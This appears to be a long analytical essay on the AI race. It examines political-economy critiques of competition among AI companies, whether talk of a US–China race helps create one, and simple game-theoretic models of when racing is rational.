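Suppose a company tests a new model for six weeks. Without rivals, it might have tested for six months, or it might have had less money and fewer testers and stopped after three weeks. Outsiders see only the six weeks. To learn what competition changed, they would need to know what a similar company does when it faces less competition.

Frontier AI developers all face much the same rivals, so researchers can't compare one that faces strong competition with one that doesn't. They could instead compare OpenAI today with OpenAI in 2020, when it had fewer competitors. But its models were then much weaker, its staff was smaller, and governments had hardly begun to regulate AI. Any of these differences, rather than competition, could explain a change in how it tests its models.

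A better method would be to study surprise releases. When a rival unexpectedly releases a strong model, researchers could check whether other companies that were about to release models shortened their tests compared with quieter months. The surprise would change the competitive pressure while leaving the technology, staff and laws almost the same. This method would still miss any pressure that is always there, because it would measure only the effect of a sudden threat.

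Such a study would need records that companies rarely publish, including when each test began, what it found, and which warnings managers overruled. The public cases are a poor substitute because companies like to announce their delays, while shortcuts usually become known only if an employee talks or something goes wrong. Researchers have had more evidence from industries such as airlines and banking, where governments deliberately changed how much competition companies faced.

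## What do critics from political economy argue?

AI companies can push one another to hurry only because people own them, fund them and let them operate. Critics from political economy begin with these arrangements, and many of them think AI safety writers have studied the race without asking who set it up. Some of these critics doubt that AI threatens humanity and treat the fear as a product of the economic system, while others share the fear and blame the system for the danger. Evidence that AI is dangerous therefore weakens the first group's case and strengthens the second's.

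### Corporations as runaway machines

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) argued that when people in Silicon Valley imagine superintelligence, they imagine "no-holds-barred capitalism". He discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that has the job of picking strawberries and, to pick more of them, destroys civilization and covers the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang compared this AI to technology startups, which also try to grow exponentially and wipe out their competitors. He wrote that a superintelligence might just as well spend its time proving theorems.

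Chiang's machine lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether a course of action is a good idea. He thought that corporations lack it too, because the people who run them can reflect but capitalism doesn't reward them for it. Chiang believed the doomsayers' fears were genuine, not a lie to distract attention from their companies. Mark Zuckerberg would have gained most from such a distraction, and he was complacent about AI. Chiang thought technologists were projecting their own habits onto a machine. If he was right, they had treated competition as a natural fact in an unusual way, by mistaking the behavior of a certain kind of company for a property of intelligence.

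Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that a company pursuing money resembles an AI pursuing paperclips, since both would ignore most of what people value, but argued that this resemblance does not show that one of the two is unreal. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, for example, but that does not make fusion power impossible. Alexander also disputed the history, saying that Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky had developed the theory before technology billionaires took it up.

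Alexander was right that the origin of a fear doesn't determine whether the danger is real. Chiang's own example supports Alexander's side. Alexander noted that Facebook's employees know people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but that the company has no incentive to act on this knowledge. A machine might likewise understand that its goal harms people and still pursue it.

But several of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang had written mainly about capitalism, and Alexander doesn't defend the companies in his reply. One reader thought the worries about capitalism and superintelligence belong together, because the organizations most likely to build a superintelligence are corporations that put money first.

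### Morozov and the doctrine of no alternative

In *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov (2023) used the term "A.G.I.-ism" for the belief that AGI is inevitable and, once safe, good for everyone. He traced this belief to neoliberalism, the program of privatization, competition and deregulation that Margaret Thatcher championed in Britain. Thatcher defended her market reforms by saying that there was no alternative, and Morozov saw the same doctrine in claims about AGI.

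Morozov thought A.G.I.-ism had inherited three biases from neoliberalism. The first is the assumption that private companies outperform public bodies. Uber once offered towns cheap rides in place of public transport, but raised prices when its investors wanted their money back, stranding people who had come to depend on it. The second is a preference for helping people adapt to bad conditions instead of changing those conditions, as when a technology venture in Chicago rewarded subway passengers for avoiding busy hours while the subway kept deteriorating. The third is a tendency to put efficiency above purposes that are hard to measure, so that a history class with a handful of students looks wasteful when judged only by enrollment.

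This argument does not depend on AI being dangerous, and Morozov left open whether it is. He thought even the safest AGI would do harm by strengthening these biases. He therefore disliked a proposal for a "Manhattan Project for A.I. Safety", because it rested on the assumption that somebody had to build AGI.

Morozov's argument joins the belief that AGI is coming with the belief that private companies should build it, but people can hold one without the other. A government that built AGI in a public laboratory would accept the first and reject the second. Even Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told Vox that it was "a real weird thing" that AI was not a government project. And Chinese officials who steer their country's AI industry hardly believe that there is no alternative to the market. So Morozov may be right to object to the idea that AGI is inevitable, even if neoliberalism explains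 only part of why people believe it.

He later looked further back than Thatcher, to the Cold War. In a passage on the website More Dark Than Shark, he asked what more democratic and less militaristic research might have emerged if computer scientists had been shielded from it. His question implies that AI grew out of rivalry between states as well as markets. A response in Boston Review agreed with him that democratic AI requires actual democracy, and gave the example of a sales bot that pressures customers to buy more. The bot does this because its owner wants more money, and making it cleverer would not change who owns it.

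### The race as an argument against antitrust

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, complained in 2023 that industry interests were "cynically" using the race with China to argue against antitrust enforcement, such as breaking up monopolies and blocking mergers. It said they also used the race to resist privacy laws and seek public money for large-scale AI. AI Now replied that President Biden's executive order on competition had treated a more competitive technology industry as the best way to serve the national interest.

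AI Now returned to the subject in *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a survey of the industry. One chapter, *The AGI Mythology*, argues that the idea that "if one company doesn't achieve it, another will" gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the harm AI already causes. It also blames people who warn of existential risk, on the grounds that describing AI as all-powerful attracts investment and encourages the belief that the United States must keep the technology from China. The chapter notes that the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a similar program in the 1980s, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI, and that the program failed to meet even its own goals.

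Other critics have documented how much governments do to keep the industry growing. Data & Society (2026), which published Chen's brief *The Big AI State* (2026), describes extraordinary intervention in the market by the Trump administration. The government has reduced the risk of building data centers, opened new markets for American AI and bought stakes in key companies. Chen noted that many people nonetheless see the administration's AI policy as deregulation, since it has weakened environmental rules for data centers and tried to block state AI laws. Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) attributes the construction boom to political decisions about subsidies, taxes and infrastructure.

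This is good evidence that policy affects the speed of the race, but weaker evidence that capitalism causes it, since a government that subsidizes AI to beat China is motivated by rivalry between states.

AI Now's remedy also creates a problem for anyone who wants a slower race. If several companies already compete too hard, breaking up the largest ones might make matters worse. *Can Antitrust Regulations Keep Up With AI?* raises this possible trade-off between competition and safety. The effect probably depends on the kind of enforcement. In Gan's model, adding a company makes the race more dangerous, but making speed less decisive for winning makes it safer. Enforcement that creates another frontier AI company could therefore add to the danger, while enforcement that stops a leader from locking in its customers could reduce it.

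The charge that safety campaigners exaggerate has held up less well. AI Now cited a survey in which 76 percent of almost five hundred AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Sarah Myers West, who co-wrote the report, had said a little earlier that she saw no convincing evidence of AI systems becoming more autonomous. The Hugging Face breach in 2026 makes that view hard to maintain. But AI Now's point about antitrust does not depend on AI being weak, because a company can use a real danger as an excuse.

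### Who gains from talk of extinction?

O'Sullivan argues more broadly that by warning of a catastrophe, executives make themselves look like humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment and little regulation. He notes that forecasters keep placing AGI five to twenty years away, close enough to justify spending now but far enough off to postpone accountability. Meanwhile, he writes, politicians neglect people whom current systems harm, such as warehouse workers under constant electronic surveillance and the content moderators who view videos of child abuse to train AI filters.

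The best replies to this accusation come from *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story in the socialist magazine Jacobin by the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024), another critic of the industry. Lovely interviewed people on every side, including Ajeya Cotra, who told him that fear of extinction is "a very anti-industry belief to have", since companies that might kill everyone would deserve very strict laws. He also looked at who had signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and other leading AI companies had signed, but most of the nearly seven hundred signers were academics. Nobody from Amazon, Apple or IBM had signed, and no executive from Meta, which would be surprising if large technology companies wanted to spread fear of extinction.

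The AI ethics researcher Deborah Raji offered Lovely a more modest version, which he found more plausible. She suggested that if companies must be the villain, they would prefer the danger to be abstract and distant. OpenAI's conduct in 2023 fits this, though it could also fit a sincere fear of future systems combined with resistance to rules for current products. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for regulation in May, but in November he said that current models were fine and needed no heavy regulation, "probably not even for the next couple of generations". He also briefly threatened to leave Europe if its rules became too onerous.

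### Accepting the danger and blaming profit

Lovely himself accepted that AI might wipe out humanity and complained that socialists had mostly ignored the possibility. He argued that companies seeking profit will press ahead and leave everyone else to bear the risk. His evidence included Google's reaction when Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into Bing. Google declared a "code red", changed how much risk it would accept and released its chatbot Bard over the objections of employees, one of whom called it "a pathological liar".

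He was also struck by what happened to organizations that began with other aims. DeepMind's founders worried about what Google, its owner, would do with their inventions, and tried to break away in 2017. Google raised their pay, and they stayed. OpenAI had a nonprofit board with a legal duty to humanity rather than to investors. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered jobs to him and all of OpenAI's staff. Most of the staff threatened to accept, and Altman was back within five days. Later reporting suggested that the board had acted because it distrusted Altman, not because it had an immediate safety concern. The episode is poor evidence that investors overruled a safety decision, but it shows how little power the board had once money and staff could move elsewhere.

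One developer at a leading AI company gave Lovely an explanation of how this happens. The leaders expect AI to make money unnecessary, so at first they seek profit mainly to raise funds. But investors then press them to seek profit for its own sake.

Lovely also answered the objection that slowing down would help China. He cited 2023 research by Helen Toner and two colleagues, who had interviewed Chinese AI researchers and were told that Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind. Toner and her colleagues added that Chinese developers relied heavily on research published abroad, so an American slowdown would probably slow them too. The gap has narrowed a good deal since then. The argument about dependence is still partly right, but an American government would now take a larger risk by relying on it.

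Lovely concluded that "it's capitalism versus humanity," but he had also described motives that would exist without capitalism. Some developers want the glory of creating a superintelligence. Many people believe that AI could destroy humanity, but only the most ambitious and risk-tolerant of them have started companies to build it. A public research program might attract the same kind of person.

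### Would socialist states race too?

When Lovely shared the essay online, one reader replied that capitalism was the wrong thing to blame. The Soviet Union abolished private profit and still built nuclear and biological weapons. In 1980 it spent a larger share of its national income on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany. It was also no more careful. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, and in 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. The reader also pointed to China, where the state sets many of the AI industry's priorities and cares about security, control and strategic competition.

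Another reader thought capitalism speeds AI up. Progress requires enormous spending on chips, and private investors will fund it if they expect to own the returns. Officials could order the same spending, but would gain little from it personally. This reader considered the difference mostly a point in capitalism's favor. The reader who had raised the Soviet example agreed that capitalism is probably faster, but doubted that the difference was large enough to make the economic system the main cause of the risk.

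Lovely conceded part of the point. The philosopher David Chalmers had also told him that socialist societies would feel strong pressure to build AGI, and Lovely had meant to describe the present, not to claim much about other systems. But he maintained that companies have more reason to hurry than governments, because a company that replaces its workers with AI can become far more profitable, whereas a government that allows mass unemployment may lose popular support. He also argued that governments are more likely to pay to reduce an externality that companies would pass on to the public.

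The Soviet nuclear program shows that states can race without private profit. A critic of capitalism might answer that a capitalist enemy forced the Soviet Union to arm, but this doesn't explain why it also fought socialist China in 1969, when both had nuclear weapons. Biological weapons are harder to blame on capitalism. The United States gave up its offensive program that same year, while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own after signing a treaty that banned such weapons.

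People can evidently run a dangerous technology carelessly without capitalism or rivalry, as they did at Chernobyl. The plant had no shareholders and no competitor trying to take its customers. Officials had kept quiet about known faults in the reactor's design, and no independent regulator could force them to act.

These cases show that abolishing capitalism would not be enough, but they leave open whether profit is harmful, because nobody can compare today's AI companies with public developers of the same technology under the same foreign pressure. The earlier two-company game, in which each fast company adds a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, helps show when ownership would matter.

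Suppose one government takes over both companies. It receives the whole prize whichever company wins, so it can expect 100 if both are careful and only 81 if both are fast, and it has no reason to race. Suppose instead that two rival governments take over one company each, and that a lead still brings 90 percent of the prize. If they care only about the prize, the numbers in the table stay the same and both race. But governments might also consider the harm a catastrophe would do to their citizens. In this game, a government that gave that harm more than three and a half times the weight of the whole prize would be careful whatever its rival did.

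Replacing private owners can therefore end a race either by giving the rivals a common owner or by giving them owners who take more of the harm into account. Lovely's defense relies on governments being the second kind of owner. The Soviet government often was not, and it could get away with this because citizens could neither vote it out nor read about its accidents. Officials blamed the deaths in Sverdlovsk, for example, on tainted meat.

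How far the profit motive explains the AI race depends on which race one means. Profit and investors explain much of the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic, which operate under the same government and have no armies. The United States and China would have reasons to compete even if neither had a private AI company. An article in Current Affairs blames both the profit motive and national rivalry. It describes a writer who went from doubting AI's power to worrying deeply about it, and who fears the technology less than its development by people who believe in free-market capitalism and nationalism. The article faults Amodei for never discussing the security dilemma, in which one country arms to defend itself, another sees a threat and arms in reply, and both end up less safe.

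The article also argues that the United States has been far more aggressive abroad than China. Even if this is true, a defender of Amodei could answer that a country's past conduct is a poor guide to how it would use a decisive military advantage it has never had. But the same answer gives China a reason to fear the United States, so it supports an agreement as much as a race.

### Critics inside the study of existential risk

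Some of this criticism comes from researchers who study existential risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who then worked at research centers on the subject in Oxford and Cambridge, criticized what they called the field's "techno-utopian approach". This approach combines the study of catastrophes with a moral vision in which humanity fulfills its potential through advanced technology. They objected that few people share this vision, and that researchers who hold it tend to assume that technological progress cannot be stopped. They accepted that catastrophes were possible, but wanted a more diverse field and democratic scrutiny of its policy recommendations.

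Kemp developed the political side of this argument in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of societal collapse. He argued that inequality and domination make societies fragile, and that a few powerful groups, including weapons makers, fossil fuel companies and AI companies, produce most of today's catastrophic risks. On this account, a small number of people are racing toward AGI, and the rest of humanity has never had a say.

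Opinion polls give this some support. Lovely reported that in the few 2023 surveys that asked, strong majorities in the United States and Britain did not want AI that matched or surpassed human abilities. But elected governments have built nuclear weapons, often with public approval, and voters who fear a foreign rival may choose to race. Democratic control in one country would also not restrain a rival that lacks it. It would help most in a race between companies under the same government, whose citizens bear the risk and could vote for a rule that applies to all the companies.

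### What the critics would do instead

All of these critics suggest something better, though their suggestions differ a great deal in how directly they deal with rivals.

| Critic | Could AI itself cause a catastrophe? | What is to blame | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang | Doubts it | Companies that pursue growth without reflection | Companies that rethink how they practice capitalism |
| Morozov | Leaves it open | Neoliberalism | Large public investment in culture and education |
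| AI Now Institute | Doubts it | Corporate power, with government help | Antitrust enforcement, stronger labor, regulation, and innovation without AI at its center |
| O’Sullivan | Calls it theoretical | Companies and investors who profit from a belief in inevitability | Public or cooperative computing, citizens' assemblies, proof of safety before release, international limits |
| Lovely | Yes | The pursuit of profit | National restrictions, international cooperation and a democratic decision |
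| Current Affairs | Takes the risk seriously | Capitalism and nationalism | Cooperation with China and a stronger United Nations |
| Cremer and Kemp | Yes | Concentrated power and unrepresentative experts | Democratic control over risky technology |

Chiang's remedy is the most vulnerable to competition. If a company has a sudden insight and stops chasing market share, its rivals can take its customers, as in the trucking example. Morozov's alternative, which has the government build libraries, might well make people wiser, but AI companies could still go on racing.

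In his later book *Obsolete*, Lovely describes AGI as a machine that produces labor itself. An owner who expects to replace most paid work has an enormous prize to defend, which is a reason to expect fierce resistance to any alternative. Lovely concludes that the companies are certain to fail only if people stop them.

O'Sullivan has the most detailed list of proposals, and some of them would bind every competitor at once. Developers would have to demonstrate that a system is safe before releasing it, and international agreements would limit the most dangerous research. Many people in AI safety want the same things, and even OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds. They are likely to disagree with O'Sullivan about who sets the rules. O'Sullivan wants workers and citizens' assemblies to have real authority over how people use AI, including the power to refuse a system that its developer has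 shown to be safe.

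## Is the AI race partly created by talk of a race?

The AI Now Institute complained that companies use a race with China as an excuse to avoid regulation. They could do this even if the race were real. Other critics go further and argue that talk of a race helps to create one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of both race rhetoric and an actual race. They thought the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they looked for other ways to describe the rush to build AI that might encourage cooperation.

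Belief in a race can produce one. Somebody claims that a rival is ahead or catching up, and a government responds with more money or looser rules. The rival notices and does the same, which looks like proof of the original claim. Something like this happened in the Cold War. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on a "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union had many more long-range missiles than the United States. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviets had only a handful. The United States built about a thousand anyway, and by around 1970 the Soviet Union had even more. The Soviets may have had other reasons for their buildup, such as their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis.

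Talk can start a race only if each side's best choice depends on what it expects of the other. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a game in which a country gets a payoff of 3 if neither side races, 1 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. If the payoff for racing alone is 4, a country should race whatever its rival does, so talk makes no difference. If it is 2.5, a country should race only if it sees more than a one in three chance that its rival will. A speech that raises its estimate from 20 to 50 percent could then start a race that neither side wanted. The paper settles on 3 for racing alone, and at that value even a slight chance that the rival will race is enough to make racing the better choice.

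### Three companies founded by worried people

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century. Google bought the company in 2014. The next year, in an email later disclosed in a lawsuit, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by 2020 some of OpenAI's own researchers were alarmed at how fast it was moving, and they left to found Anthropic.

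These founders all had real rivals. Google owned DeepMind, and OpenAI had built GPT-3, then the most impressive language model. But each new company gave the others a reason to hurry, as when Google declared its "code red" over OpenAI's technology. In Gan's model, a third racing company makes a catastrophe more likely if it is no more careful than the others.

Profit does not explain the start of this chain well, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit without a product. In his email, Altman argued from the belief that AI was coming anyway. The decision to found OpenAI would probably have gone differently without that belief, which is the kind of evidence the critics need.

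Profit explains the later stages much better. Mark Zuckerberg did not share the founders' fears, yet Meta also spends enormous sums on frontier models. Once chatbots had millions of customers, large technology companies had reason to compete whatever they believed about catastrophe. The founders' worries may have started the race some years earlier, but it would now continue without them.

### Selling Washington a race with China

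Transformer, a publication on AI policy, traces American fears of losing to China to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, when senators were questioning Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind.

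People worried about catastrophic risk also helped turn talk of a race into policy. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Jason Matheny, one of the officials behind the controls, had studied existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong and colleagues modeled an AI race. Open Philanthropy, which paid for much work on AI safety, also funded two research organizations that shaped the administration's thinking. Some officials came to believe that whoever built AGI first would gain a lasting advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took this view in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), writing that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. He then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centers.

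The companies have often used the story to oppose regulation. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and offered competition with China as a reason to relax copyright rules. These examples show that companies find the argument useful, but they are weaker evidence that it changes decisions. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but mainly because it covered only the largest models.

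A clearer case came in May 2026, when President Trump was about to sign an order setting up voluntary government reviews of frontier models before release. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, Lawfare reported. Trump explained that "we're leading China" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. According to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), his former adviser David Sacks had warned him that the voluntary reviews might turn into a licensing system. Sacks considers the race potentially existential, but he also opposes federal regulation of AI in general, so he might have objected even without competition from China. The White House released a version of the order on June 2, less than two weeks later.

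In September, Trump rejected AI company leaders' calls for a slowdown, again treating AI as a contest with China (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). But the belief in a race has not ruled out diplomacy. That same month, concerns about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's coming meeting with Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

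Critics often accuse the companies both of using the race cynically and of creating it, but these accusations are in tension, because talk creates a race only to the extent that somebody believes it and acts differently. R. David Edelman, a former technology adviser to President Obama, described the race as more of an after-the-fact "rationalization of policy" in the United States (interview in Hass (2026), *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*). If he is right, officials who stopped talking about China would probably find another reason for the same policies.

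### What China wanted, and how it responded

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject of his earlier paper with Cave. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his conclusion that the story that China is racing toward superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Chinese policy gives considerable support to the idea that talk of a race helps create one. According to Transformer, the government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The strategy concentrates on spreading AI through industry, partly to help an economy with an aging population. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state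 project to build AGI would probably require.

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* debated the issue in early 2025 and judged that the skeptic had the better case. One Chinese ministry had announced funding for AGI, but the projects used data centers with only 1,024 chips each, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The Chinese company Baidu had also waited months for a government license before releasing its chatbot to the public, which suggests that the country was not in a desperate hurry.

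American chip controls may have made China more competitive by making it want its own chips more urgently, but China already had that goal. After the controls, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two materials used in making chips, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes this as a feedback loop in which each side's fear confirms the other's. But this was China's third such fund in a decade, and the first dates from 2014, three years before the American alarm began.

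Chinese successes then became evidence for the American story of a race. In January 2025, on the day Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety, DeepSeek released R1, a model that approached the best American ones. Sacks responded that R1 showed how competitive the race was, and that Trump had been right to revoke the order.

The effect can run in the other direction too. At a conference in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant complained that the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. This is only one person's account, but it describes the step that a self-fulfilling race requires. Once two countries expect a race, even a proposal to slow down can look like a way of winning it. In September 2026 the state newspaper Global Times quoted experts who thought that Americans who wanted to slow AI down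 and those who did not shared the aim of containing China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). The experts had some reason for suspicion, since Amodei wanted both a slower pace and tight chip controls.

### Competition without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" because AI development has no endpoint like the moon landing, which ended the space race. Rivals also learn from the leader. Google published a new design for language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and revealed little about how it worked. But the release showed that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. A country that speeds up may therefore help its rival speed up too.

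Some technological leads do last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where the leader's advantage depends on factories and on manufacturing skills that are hard to copy. Self-improving AI might also create a lasting lead, although Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, takes the opposite view and calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China.

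If Arbel and Tokson are right, many politicians are wrong about what they could win. The rivalry could continue without that mistake, since carmakers have competed for more than a century without a finish line. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge, warns that the arms race framing can become self-fulfilling. One contributor, Verity Harding, rejects the framing because it encourages nationalism and sidelines countries such as Britain, but she still regards competition between nations over AI as inevitable. Another, the historian of war Lawrence Freedman, argues that domestic pressures can lock states into competitions as much as real strategic needs do.

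### Rivalry that needs no encouragement

Several Chinese companies have said openly that they want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that "our destination is AGI", and the head of Moonshot AI called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, argued that because about half of the world's economic output goes to wages, AI that could do most human work would create the largest industry in the world. ChinaTalk reported that Alibaba planned to spend about $52 billion on computing over three years, which is less than Amazon alone spent in 2024. Wu's commercial reason for building AGI would hold even if Americans had never talked about a race.

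Edelman doubted that the race drives most American policy but thought it was "more baked into the dynamic in China", where competition has become a political and economic imperative. This is hard to reconcile with Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that Americans invented nearly all of the race. The two may be describing different contests, because a country can compete hard in manufacturing, chips and exports without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

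The American chip controls also limit the computing power of Chinese AI companies and slow their progress, as Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, told Hass. Any government would have reason to respond to such a measure, whatever its rival said about a race. Still, American officials adopted the controls partly because they feared that China might reach AGI first, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*.

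A dispute over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, points to real rivalry between companies. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Arbel and Tokson, who cite these figures, add that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT, a sign that it had learned from OpenAI's outputs too. If the accusations are true, these companies went to great trouble to keep up. But a company that wanted to follow closely and cheaply would also copy, and copying cannot easily put anyone in the lead.

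### How to tell the two kinds of race apart

Records of government decisions would help most in answering this question, but few are public. If Chinese planners justified new spending by pointing to American speeches and chip controls, the race would be at least partly self-fulfilling. It would be largely independent of what Americans said and did if the planners wrote mostly about growth and an aging workforce, and had planned the spending before the Americans acted.

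In a real race to AGI, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would expect governments to invest heavily in the most advanced systems, researchers to stop moving between countries, and companies to stop publishing their models. These signs are now mixed. Xi committed China to open-source AI in July 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, but Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States. Such signs can show that a race has begun, but not what caused it.

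Relaxing the export controls would be a better test. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If China is building its own chips only because of the controls, it should now slow down. But if it carries on, that would not prove it would have built them without the controls, because a country that has lost its supply once has good reason to expect to lose it again.

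Researchers could also compare how China reacts to American breakthroughs and to American threats, such as hostile speeches. This would help separate the effects of the technology from the effects of talk about a race, since either can change without the other. The few cases so far suggest that Chinese companies respond to the technology, as DeepSeek did within months of o1. The Chinese state has responded more visibly to American restrictions, for example by limiting exports of gallium and germanium. If that pattern holds, American restraint would do more to calm the rivalry between the two governments than between their companies.

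## When is it reasonable to plan around competition as a given?

Whether competition is a fixed fact depends on who is deciding, whom they can act with and how much time they have. Anthropic cannot make OpenAI delay a model. The US Congress could delay both companies' models, but passing the law would probably take more than a month, and Congress could not bind DeepSeek. The American and Chinese governments could bind all three companies if they spent some years negotiating a treaty that both trusted. So even when a company is right to treat a rival's next release as given, it can be wrong to assume that the next ten years of rivalry are fixed too.

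### The case for working within the race

Scott Alexander argued for accepting competition in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, a 2022 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wanted to explain why people who feared AI did not fight AI companies the way environmentalists fight oil companies. He argued that shaming the companies would mostly hurt those most capable of shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, would then take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. Government regulation might slow both, he wrote, but it would not bind China, which might then build it in 2048.

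Alexander also thought that people in AI safety could lose a useful alliance with the AI companies, which paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. Most of the researchers the field hoped to recruit liked AI research and might come to see safety advocates as enemies.

Alexander said he made up the dates, and the answer depends on them. Suppose superintelligence built in 2040 would carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe if OpenAI built it and a 30 percent risk if Facebook did. A four-year delay would make up for Facebook's carelessness if safety research reduced the remaining risk by about 10 percent a year. With a thirty-year delay, which Alexander also considered possible, a reduction of a little over 1 percent a year would be enough.

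His argument works best as advice to a small group of campaigners who, in 2022, could influence a few friendly companies and hardly anyone else. He left open the possibility that the race could be changed. He imagined a coalition with labor unions and privacy advocates, and rules that would let only three large companies research AGI, slowly and carefully. He thought an agreement with China sounded really hard, but he conceded the point ("Okay, fine, you win this one") when policy researchers asked whether it was harder than aligning a superintelligent AI.

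### Valuable technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, who has surveyed hundreds of AI researchers about the future of their field, answered Alexander and others later that year. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people in AI safety met enormous technical problems with enthusiasm and dismissed political ones as hopeless. She doubted that economic pressure forces people to develop every valuable technology, and gave examples of ones they had slowed or avoided:

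- The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.
- Concerns about safety or ethics held back nuclear power, fracking and genetically modified food.
- Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, organized a moratorium and then banned certain experiments.
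- Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even though these might make them more competitive and no explicit agreement stops them. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited babies' genes.

These cases show that people don't always build whatever is profitable. They are weaker evidence about a race in which coming second looks disastrous, because falling behind on a strep vaccine didn't threaten any country's security. Genetic modification is closer to such a race, but any national advantage from it would take decades to appear. Grace's list also includes biological weapons, which the Soviet Union kept developing in secret after promising not to.

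She pointed out that restraint doesn't always require a treaty. People everywhere avoid eating sand because they know it would do them no good. If a certain kind of AI would probably kill whoever built it, good information might be enough to stop most people from building it. But many developers think the danger is smaller, or that the prize is worth the risk.

### When is racing a mistake?

Grace compared three games in which two players each decide whether to build something, at a cost of 1 unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. In the second game, if anyone builds, both players lose everything they have, which is worth 10 units each. In the third, this destruction has a 50 percent chance of happening, and if it doesn't, the players divide their possessions as in the arms race. This is what one player can expect:

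| Its choice and its rival's | Arms race | Certain destruction | 50% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, while the rival builds | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| Hold back, while the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Build, while the rival holds back | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Hold back, while the rival holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A player in the arms race should build no matter what its rival does, and a player facing certain destruction should never build. In the third game, each player does best by copying the other. With these payoffs, this holds whenever the chance of destruction is between 45 and 90 percent.

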